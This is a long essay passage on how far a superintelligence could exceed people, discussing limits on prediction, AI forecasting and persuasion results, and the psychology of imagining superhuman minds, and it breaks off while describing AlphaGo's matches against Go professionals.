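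*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage from strong superiority on only one or two dimensions. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no better than those of the people they conquered. The example is weaker than it looks, because smallpox and local allies explain much of the conquistadors' success, but the general point holds for research. A system that designs drugs far better than any chemist will cure diseases even if it is worse than humans or animals at other tasks.

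### Tasks with a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the single scale, but they put more weight on a different argument. They accept that AI will keep improving, but think there is little left to gain on many real tasks, because chance decides part of the outcome and people already do nearly as well as chance allows. Kahneman and Klein illustrated the role of chance by noting that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been female, and that nobody could have forecast the twentieth century without knowing that they weren't.

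Forecasters measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, so lower is better. On the version that runs from 0 to 2, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. Suppose an event has a chance *p* of happening, given everything that anyone could find out, and a forecaster says *q*. The score to expect is

2(*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is what Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error, which remains even when the forecast is perfect. If the true chance is 70 percent and a forecaster says 60, the expected score is 0.02 + 0.42 = 0.44. A perfect forecast of 70 percent would score 0.42, which is hardly better.

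In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They consider chess an exception because it rewards fast calculation and most real tasks don't.

They also think AI should be compared with a person who uses AI, not with an unaided person. Early humans had nearly the same biology as modern ones but far less power over their surroundings, because they lacked the tools and knowledge. This is a good reason not to treat brainpower as the whole of capability, but the comparison they propose is easy for the human side to win. In chess, as they admit, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves, so the pair matches the program only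 because the person has stopped contributing.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

For some tasks, we can calculate the ceiling on performance. Heninger (2023) does this for a simplified pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, stand at the corners of a triangle with a gap *L* of 5 centimetres between them. A ball bounces between the disks without friction, and the player who launches it wants it to stay among them for as long as possible.

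Imagine two launches along parallel lines a tiny distance *d* apart. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is round, its surface faces a slightly different way at each point. The two directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so tilting the surface by some angle turns the ball's new path by twice that angle. The balls therefore leave the disk on paths that spread apart by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

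(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

The distance grows at least fivefold at every bounce, so after *N* bounces it is at least 5<sup>*N*</sup> × *d*. Heninger starts with an error the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Distance between the two paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the distance between the two balls is greater than a disk's radius, so if one is heading for the centre of a disk, the other misses it. Nobody can start with a smaller error, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. More intelligence wouldn't help either, because the geometry is already simple and the calculation already assumes a perfect simulation and a perfect launcher.

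Geometry and one fact about atoms are enough to firmly establish that even a superintelligence could not predict everything about this pinball table. The conclusion doesn't rely on intuitions about what such a mind, which nobody has met, would be like. People who feel sure that a superintelligence could predict anything are wrong about this table, as is anyone who assumes pinball is easy to predict because it looks easy.

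The calculation doesn't put people near the limit, though. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict the ball's path for only four bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely extends this to 12, which is a small gain for such a large improvement but still triples how far ahead the player can predict.

A limit on predicting the ball's path does not always limit what a player can achieve. Heninger notes that professionals rarely let the ball bounce among the disks, because they catch it on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. His limit also applies only if nobody touches the ball after the launch. Someone who could nudge it after every few bounces would never have to predict the thirteenth bounce.

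### How close forecasters are to the limit

Before Narayanan and Kapoor, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that prediction errors accumulate the further ahead anyone looks, and that this limits how useful intelligence can be. Kaj Sotala responds to him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a review of research on human expertise. Sotala accepts that there are limits but sees no reason to think people are near them.

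His best evidence is how much people differ. Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, which asked questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union, identified a small group of "superforecasters". After one year their Brier score was 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants, and after two years it was 0.07. Some of that gain may have come from easier questions. But the superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, so the others had clearly not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.

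People also work with very small models of the world. Klein found that a mental simulation usually has about three causes and six steps. One professor forecast fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was slower to close failing factories than it had promised. Computer models can already handle thousands of variables, and adding one for the government's willingness to close factories might have corrected his error.

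The limit can also move. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists worked out which measurements mattered. In the formula above, *p* is the chance given everything anyone could find out, so a better theory or a new instrument can push *p* towards 0 or 1 and shrink the error that had looked irreducible.

Tests of AI forecasters now bear directly on the prediction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. On harder questions, the system did worse than prediction markets, where people bet on events, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. The market therefore can't have been at the limit, since adding the system's forecasts improved on it.

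In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 while the AI systems had kept improving. The institute had listed the same caveat.

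In a more recent live contest, ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

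Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still barely held in December 2026. If there is a ceiling at the human level, the systems should stop improving when they reach it; otherwise, they should continue past it. Their scores on reaching the human level would look the same in either case.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander gives about a 70 percent chance that AI forecasters will go well past people. Daniel Reeves had argued the opposite, citing a 2010 study he co-wrote in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports results and 6 percent on box office revenue. Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games hard to predict, while nobody deliberately makes wars hard to predict. He then estimates the best possible forecaster's score by assuming that its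 lead over top human forecasters will match some earlier lead. On his scale, professional superforecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100.

| Earlier lead | Best possible score | Its forecast of an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| The best forecasting team over other superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
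| Chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

These are rough figures, as he admits, and choosing among the rows is another reference class problem. All of them describe a modest advantage on any one question, but modest advantages add up over many questions. A gambler who wins 54 percent of even bets has about a 99 percent chance of being ahead after a thousand bets.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion counts more strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor, though it doesn't quite test what they predicted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems changed people's minds more, even though the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In a final experiment,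 AI raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

The experts lost because the AI systems produced more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with a system that the researchers had restricted to human speed and human-length messages. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that speed makes no difference in most areas, but it seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage here.

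But Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a ceiling on AI's ability to persuade people to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, arguing that people often give to charity anyway. That objection also applies to the new experiment. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or about to be. Neither prediction had failed by December 2026 as Narayanan and Kapoor worded them.

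It is also unclear how far the laboratory results apply elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, yet finds no sign of superhuman persuasion outside the studies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the advantage probably doesn't extend to the real world, where persuasion includes building relationships and holding the attention of millions.

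Kapoor and Narayanan continued to defend their general view in 2026. In a May post for their newsletter, they and three colleagues criticised Google's announcement that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. They granted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This evidence is compatible with ceilings, because working longer doesn't make an election less random, but it does suggest that a good deal of engineering has no ceiling.

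### Universal explainers

Deutsch's argument is more ambitious because it covers every subject. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes several inventions that went from doing some tasks of a certain kind to doing all of them. Roman numerals needed new symbols for ever larger numbers. With ten digits and place value, we can write any whole number, and an eleventh digit wouldn't let us write any more. Computers made the same change. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can.

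Deutsch believes that people have made this jump in understanding. They can create new explanations, and he sees no limit to what such explanations can cover. Chimpanzees have not made the jump, so the step from chimpanzee to human is not the first of many similar steps. An AI could think faster or remember more, but people could use computers to make up the difference and, with enough time, follow any idea it had.

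If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence can't exist, and AI could surpass humans only in speed and numbers. That would support measuring AI in Nobel laureates, because enough laureates with enough time could do whatever the research system did. The drawing that puts a village idiot and Einstein side by side, with a long empty line to their right, would also be misleading, because nothing on that line would be beyond Einstein's understanding.

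The universality of people is a conjecture, however, not a mathematical result like the universality of computers. Someone could carry out every step of Deep Blue's search on paper and never understand why the move was good. Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. He is addressing people who hope to build human-like minds in silicon, but the point also weakens Deutsch's argument, because people have limited time and memory too.

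### How large a difference in speed could be

Deutsch allows for differences in speed and memory, so how reassuring his argument is depends on how large those differences can be. Kelly suspects they are small. He argues that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit too, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But a finite limit can still be very far above the human level, just as the speed of light is finite but about 25 million times that of the best sprinter.

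Human brains seem to be in the sprinter's position. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, as *How smart could a superintelligence get?* points out. Suppose a chip needed a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one firing. At a billion switches a second it would still be faster by a factor of

1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

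The page gives this only as a lower bound on the speed that physics allows for human-style thinking, not as an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain. A machine also doesn't have to sleep or eat, and it can copy itself and share what each copy has learned.

A calculation based on energy gives a similar answer. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat. A brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Its connections pass on something like 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. A signal does more than erase one bit, but each would have to be equivalent to erasing millions of bits for the brain to be anywhere near the limit. These calculations, like the one for pinball, show that there is a lot of room above people,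 but not what a mind would do with it.

A machine thinking at 10,000 times human speed would do 833 years' worth of human thinking in a month. An idea that took it a month might be understandable in Deutsch's sense and still take a person more than ten lifetimes to work through.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 offers evidence for both sides. The first version had 17.4 million lines. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which would take the same reader under four weeks. As Deutsch would expect, an explanation far too long for anyone turned out to have a version close to a length people can manage. But a machine did the shortening, and nobody knows whether every long proof has a short version.

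### Newport's scepticism

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist and author Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He thinks it is many key innovations away, and that making language models bigger "won't be nearly enough". He calls the idea that AI will improve itself a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He also says that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that play games, study proteins and drive cars, have very little to do with language models.

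Two months later a language model and a mathematician proved the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, so his last remark now looks wrong. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had a related doubt. He is a skilled forecaster, and in 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, partly because they didn't seem able to produce insights at the edge of human knowledge. He gave up this doubt in August, after models began solving important open problems in mathematics.

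Newport's main claim has held up better. A computer can check a proof, and companies can train a model on millions of problems whose answers they can check. Tadepalli argues that the critical question is whether this progress will extend to tasks with no clear test of success, and results on persuasion outside the laboratory suggest that so far it has not. In forecasting, the systems had only matched human forecasters. None of these results shows that a system far better than people at nearly everything exists, or that anyone knows how to build one.

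The claim about making models bigger is difficult to test because companies change their training methods at the same time. If they succeed, Newport can say that the new methods were the missing innovations. He also says that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, so he can't know that it is a fairy tale. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates AI's direction from how fast and how far it will go. The results of 2026 are much stronger evidence about direction than about speed or extent. The firmest known limits on how far AI will go come from calculations like Heninger's, which cover only narrow tasks.

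## Why people picture a very clever person

Calculations like Heninger's settle a few narrow questions. For the rest, people have to imagine a superintelligence, and they usually picture a person. In the forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a writer uses Einstein as the concrete example of human intelligence and asks readers for an equivalent for superintelligence. People often start with a faster version of someone like Einstein. *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Urban, 2015) describes their first thought as a human mind that does ten years' thinking in five minutes.

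Picturing a superintelligence as a very clever person is a bias if it leads people to wrong estimates that a different starting point would have avoided, but a sensible default if they have nothing better to start from. Psychologists can't directly test which it is, because they have no superintelligence to compare with what people imagine. They have studied how people invent unfamiliar creatures, think about non-human minds and extend a trend past the data. Most of these experiments didn't involve machines, so some are more relevant to AI than others.

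### Animals from another planet

In a 1994 study, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine animals on a distant planet. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when he told people to use their wildest imagination. Creatures invented by science-fiction writers followed the same pattern.

In a later experiment on where the features came from, 30 students each listed the first 20 animals they could think of, producing 147 different animals. Another 71 students drew a creature from a planet very different from Earth, then wrote down what had influenced them. Forty-five of the 71, or 63 percent, named a particular Earth animal. Only 19 percent of the statements mentioned other influences, such as science-fiction books and films. The second group tended to borrow from the animals that the first group had listed most often. People seem to start with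 whatever comes to mind most easily and then change parts of it.

Intelligence makes people think of humans in particular, even though it doesn't require a human body. In another study, students drew extraterrestrials with an assigned attribute. Their drawings had more human bodily features when the attribute was one that other students considered central to being human, such as intelligence or emotional complexity.

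Experiments like Ward's may exaggerate the effect, because the word "animal" reminds people of familiar animals. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises this objection and describes an experiment that used abstract shapes instead. The objection matters less for AI, since the word "superintelligence" similarly reminds people of familiar kinds of intelligence.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can check whether the drawings are accurate. Eyes have evolved independently many times on Earth, so animals elsewhere may well have them too. The experiments show that people rely on familiar cases, but not that they are wrong to do so. They also concern what a thing is like, not how much it can do, so they are some evidence that people will imagine a superintelligence using human methods, but almost none about whether people will overestimate or underestimate what it achieves.

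### Minds without human limits

People have long thought about God as a mind that is supposed to have no human limits. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, compared what university students said they believed about God with how they understood stories about God. In three story tasks, the students often relied on a humanlike idea of God that contradicted their stated beliefs, and they distorted the stories without noticing. For example, someone who believes that God can attend to everything at once might remember God finishing with one prayer before turning to the next.

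Someone who defines a superintelligence correctly can still make the same mistake. They may agree that it runs as thousands of copies and then imagine it reading one paper at a time. Barrett and Keil changed how humanlike the students' idea of God was by making them more aware of their beliefs, so reminders may help with AI too. But religious teaching often describes God in human terms, so the students may have learned some of these habits rather than developed them naturally. *Anthropomorphism or preparedness?* (Barrett and Richert, 2003) also questions the common idea that children begin by thinking of God as a big person in the sky.

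Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. In 2007 Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that people do it more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand the thing and deal with it effectively, and when they lack social contact.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the second condition in five studies. When they made a non-human agent seem less predictable, people attributed more human qualities to it. If Vinge was right that people can't foresee what a superintelligence would do, anyone judging one will be especially tempted to imagine it as a person.

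Once people attribute one human trait to a machine, they tend to add others. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. People who read that it was sentient also rated it as more autonomous, although the two abilities are separate. Those who read that it was autonomous also rated it as more sentient, but this effect was weaker. These experiments are closer to the present question because they involve AI, but the AI was imaginary, and the researchers measured what kind of mind people saw in it, not how much they thought it could accomplish.

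### Predictions about real machines

Researchers can check people's expectations against machines that already exist. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people made a series of decisions, some about money, and predicted what OpenAI's model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. For example, if people gave away $40 on average and the model gave away $100, a prediction of $50 would be much closer to the human figure. Researchers can measure this error, which they can't do when someone imagines an alien with eyes, but the study tested predictions about choices, not capability.

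In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants tended to overestimate how well AI agents would perform compared with themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. Spearman found that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so participants may have been applying a rule that works for people. The study is direct evidence of how people judge machine ability, but only for tasks that people could do themselves. It also shows that people don't always underestimate machines.

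People can come to see AI as more human without seeing it as more capable. *From tools to thieves* (2025) tracked the metaphors people used for AI over 12 months. They increasingly compared it to a teacher or a friend and less often to a computer or a search engine, and the researchers' measure of anthropomorphism rose by 34 percent. The warmth implied by the metaphors rose by 41 percent, while the competence they implied fell by 8 percent.

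We can learn more from surveys about what people associate with AI today than about how they imagine a superintelligence. Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) reports that 29 percent of American adults thought first of chatbots and 8 percent of robots or science fiction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five years. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that experts put more weight on benefits and less on risks than the public does. But these results are about dates, benefits and dangers, so two people who both expect superhuman AI within five years might still picture it very differently, one as a better chatbot and the other as a planet-sized brain.

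### Treating doubling as a small increase

People who have numbers to work with can still go badly wrong. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five years of pollution figures that were growing exponentially and asked them to predict later ones. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives the formula that described their answers. If the true figure is multiplied by *e*<sup>*b*</sup> each year, people continue the series as if the multiplier were

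*αe*<sup>*βb*</sup>,

where *α* is 1 or slightly more and *β* is usually below 0.2.

Suppose pollution doubles every year. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, people continue the series as if it grew by a factor of 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 15 percent a year. They expect pollution to double in five years, but it will actually grow 32-fold. Showing people more of the series doesn't help. They do much better when the numbers fall instead of rise, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, so a person might find it easier to extend a falling price per calculation than the same trend expressed as a rising number of calculations per dollar.

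People also underestimated exponential growth during the coronavirus pandemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people guessed the number of cases on each of five days that had just passed, 17 to 21 March 2020. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended 20 graphs each. Their predictions fell far short on ordinary axes, but some were near the target on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplication and exponential growth becomes a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that 521 people extended straight lines precisely and with little bias.

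This work applies fairly directly to things like the number of AI chips in the world, which people can count and which has grown by a steady multiple. Anyone who distrusts their intuition about that growth can calculate it. The work applies much less to what AI achieves. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, progress speeds up far less than research effort grows, so a person who had learned to always expect explosive growth would predict the effort correctly but overestimate the discoveries.

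### Outside the range of practice

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) tested what people predict when they know a relationship well but have practised on only part of it. They taught 108 students how the amount of an unknown substance affected a person's level of arousal. The amount could be anything from 0 to 100, but during 200 practice trials it was always between 30 and 70. After each guess, the students saw the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 250. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 inside the practised range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

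By the end of practice, the students' guesses were off by 2.4 units on average. They were nearly as accurate on new amounts inside the practised range, where they were off by 3.2 units. They did worse outside that range, and the direction of the error depended on which of three rules they had learned.

| Rule | What happens outside the practised range | Students' predictions there |
|---|---|---|
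| *y* = 2.2*x* + 30 | Continues in a straight line | Too low |
| *y* = 200(1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/23</sup>) | Levels off at the top, drops steeply at the bottom | Too high |
| *y* = 210 − (*x* − 50)<sup>2</sup>/12 | Drops faster and faster on both sides | Too high |

The third rule gives 1.7 at both ends of the scale. Seven of the 36 students who learned it failed to extend the curve on one or both sides. Even without those seven, the average prediction was about 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. The students had noticed that the curve turned down but not how steeply it would fall. DeLosh and his colleagues reproduced most of the results with a model in which people remember individual cases and extend beyond them in a roughly straight line. In a second experiment, 24 students learned about a plant hormone without being told to look for a rule, and they made nearly the same errors.

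Good performance within the practised range didn't predict who would do well outside it. Two students whose practice results were similar to the others' kept repeating answers from practice, however far the new amounts were from the old ones. Similarly, a person who is excellent at judging scientists may or may not be good at judging something far more capable than any scientist.

If people also extend capability in a roughly straight line, they will underestimate a superintelligence when each improvement brings larger gains than the last, and overestimate it when the gains shrink, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect on many tasks. The experiment can't show whether the gains grow or shrink for minds. The students' task was also easier than judging a superintelligence, because they had a numbered scale and a rule that held everywhere on it.

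Urban's best-known illustration extends a pattern in much the same way. He draws a staircase with animals on the lower steps and humans above them, then places a machine two steps above humans. He says its advantage over us would be as vast as ours over chimpanzees. He points out that a chimpanzee can see a skyscraper but can't understand that anyone built it, which is a good example of not even knowing what one is missing. But the staircase uses the distance from chimpanzee to human as its unit, and nobody knows whether that unit can measure capabilities beyond ours.

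People may also abandon a pattern they have learned. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that people tended to fall back on their earlier beliefs outside the range of examples they had learned from, even after learning the rule very well. An engineer who has watched AI systems improve for years might similarly go back to imagining a person when asked about a system far beyond current ones.

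### Why nobody has had the practice

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition are valid cues and a chance to learn them. The second can't hold for a capability level nobody has seen, because nobody, including the people who build AI, can check their judgments against a system that has never existed.

Experts can be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, can be reliable on figures such as unpaid invoices but much less reliable at spotting fraud. Similarly, an AI researcher might judge the next model well but have no special insight into a superintelligence.

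One objection is that practice with weaker systems may help people judge stronger ones. Each new model lets researchers check what they expected of a slightly better system, and over several years they could become good at guessing one step ahead. This practice satisfies the second condition for the next small step. To judge a system many steps ahead, researchers would still have to extrapolate from the cases they had seen, as DeLosh's students did.

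When people lack the skill to answer a hard question, an answer usually comes to mind anyway, often because they have replaced the question with an easier one. Kahneman and Klein use the example of Julie, a student who read fluently at age four. People asked to guess her average grade at university choose one as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Someone who wonders what a superintelligence would discover may likewise be answering the easier question of how impressive a genius they can imagine.

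The starting point also influences the answer. People who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 estimate a higher price than people who first consider $30,000. The gap between their estimates can be $35,000, half the gap between the starting figures, and they deny that the first figure affected them. Similarly, someone who starts by imagining Einstein and someone who starts with Yudkowsky's planet-sized computer could reach very different estimates of AI's capabilities, each sure of having judged independently. Nobody has run that experiment, but this effect, called anchoring, occurs in courtrooms and property sales as well as in laboratories, so it would be surprising if it didn't affect judgments about AI.

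Intuitions formed without experience of similar cases can still be right. Kahneman and Klein point out that they are often useful, though less trustworthy than intuitions based on such experience. For example, a person who guesses that a superintelligence would cure most cancers in a year may be right.

### The case for starting with a person

People need a starting point for imagining an unfamiliar agent, and humans are the only beings with a long record of doing research. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises claims about human-level AI, quotes Epley and his colleagues, who describe knowledge about humans as a "readily accessible base for induction" about unknown agents. This explains why people start with humans, and it is also a fair defence of doing so. A calculator or a thunderstorm would be a worse starting point because neither does research.

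Today's AI also resembles people more than an arbitrary machine would. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies design them to imitate human behaviour, as *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) explains. People who ask a model for advice and expect a humanlike reply are usually right.

This resemblance is most useful for predicting how a system will talk, and less useful for working out how it reaches its answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that humanlike performance need not come from a humanlike mind, and adds that decades of science fiction have encouraged people to think otherwise. The resemblance is even less useful for estimating how far a system could exceed people, because models don't learn only from human text.

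Picturing a person is sensible only as a first guess, and the bias lies in not changing that guess when there is a known reason to. Some changes are easy, such as allowing for a machine's ability to copy itself. Someone who goes through such differences one at a time may avoid the mistake made by the students Barrett and Keil studied, who believed one thing and imagined another. This won't correct for differences nobody has thought of, and the best anyone can do about those is allow for a wide range of outcomes.

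### Picturing a light-year

Better pictures may not be what people need. A light-year is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Walking that far at five kilometres an hour, without stopping, would take more than 200 million years, which is no easier to picture than the distance itself. Astronomers use light-years every day without trouble because they don't rely on pictures. As the Earth goes around the Sun, a nearby star appears to shift slightly against more distant ones, and simple geometry turns half of the total shift into a distance:

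distance in parsecs = 1 / shift in arcseconds.

An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and a parsec is about 3.26 light-years. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, has a shift of about 0.77 arcseconds, so it is 1.3 parsecs away, or 4.2 light-years.

We can work out some facts about a superintelligence without being able to picture it. Nobody can picture a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, but anyone can work out how much thinking it would do in a year. The forum post about concrete concepts compares NASA's experimental X-43 aircraft, which flew at 3.27 kilometres a second, with light, which travels through air at about 299,700 kilometres a second, some 92,000 times as fast. The writer concludes that a better mind could surely build a faster aircraft. That is reasonable, and it doesn't require imagining the mind or the aircraft. But the comparison gives only an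 upper limit on speed, and we can't use it to work out how close any engineer could get. Air resistance and heat would stop an aircraft long before it approached the speed of light.

Campbell's claim that nobody can write the story of an amplified human is about what people can picture, and it can be true even if estimates are possible. Estimating discoveries is so difficult because nobody has a tested rule for inferring a mind's results from its abilities, as astronomers have for inferring a star's distance from its shift. A more vivid picture wouldn't supply such a rule, and it might do harm if people mistook its vividness for evidence.

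The forum writer wants a picture for a different reason, to feel as worried as the arguments seem to justify. Gas companies add a smell to natural gas so that people notice leaks, and the writer hopes a concrete idea of superintelligence would work the same way. But a smell is useful only if it comes from a real leak, and a frightening picture of superintelligence would be just as frightening if the danger were small.

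Games offer something closer to the astronomers' method, because Elo ratings let people compare players without picturing what it is like to be 600 points better. Go and chess also have experts who spent their lives judging human play and then had to judge machines stronger than any human.

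## How well Go and chess experts judged play stronger than their own

Programs overtook the best Go and chess players in public, and later games tested what the experts had said about play above their own level. Few other fields have a record of people's intuitions about a higher level being tested in this way.

### Stones and rating points

Go players measure differences in strength with handicap stones. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In an even game, Black moves first and White gets about seven points to compensate. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board. A player who needs three stones to win half the games against a stronger player is three stones weaker.

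Chess players use Elo ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and if an opponent's rating is higher than yours by *D*, the score you should expect per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>).

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. The best chess programs are rated about 3,700, which is 863 points above a human rated 2,837, about the level of the world's best player. Since 10<sup>863/400</sup> is about 144, the human should expect 1/145 of a point per game, or one draw and no wins in roughly 70 games.

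Hardly anyone has played a series of games against the strongest programs. Their ratings come mostly from games against other programs, and weaker programs link those ratings to human ones. The estimated gap between a human and the top program therefore depends on the rating formula holding at every step between them, and small errors at each step add up.

The human's own losses would say very little about the size of the gap. After each game, a player's rating changes by

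*K* × (actual score − expected score),

where *K* is usually 10 for top players. The human in this example would lose 0.07 points for each defeat. A hundred defeats in a row would cost less than 7 points, while a single draw would gain almost 5.

### How far away perfect play is

Ratings only compare players with one another. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every predicted result the same, so a rating of 3,700 doesn't show how much stronger play could get.

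In the Go forum thread *Human level far below the optimum*, hyperpape recalled an argument that the growing share of draws between top chess programs lets people estimate how far those programs are from perfection. Another member put the gap at 400 to 800 rating points, and wrote that a chess player would have to be very far from perfect not to draw even one game in a thousand against a perfect opponent. A program that can manage that one draw scores at least 0.0005 per game, so even a perfect opponent can lead it by at most about 1,320 points in games between them.

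Go has no such limit, because the compensation for moving second normally includes half a point, which rules out draws. If a perfect player always beat a certain professional by exactly half a point, the Elo formula would put no upper limit on the gap between them, because Elo measures how reliably a player wins. Handicap stones measure how large an advantage the weaker player needs, and here a single extra stone would be more than enough to reverse every result. A member of the same forum suggested that a player could be more than 1,000 Elo points short of perfection while "God" still couldn't give that player one stone and win.

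An expert who calls a Go program "slightly stronger" may mean that it gains a few points of territory or that it wins a little more than half the time. These can be very different, because a few points can decide nearly every game at the top level.

### Lee Sedol's forecast

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, along with a match in March against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the game's history. Programs had taken decades to get from beginner level to this point. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reports that Fan and the match referee, Toby Manning, had both expected Fan to win. Manning said people thought a program of that strength was another ten years away.

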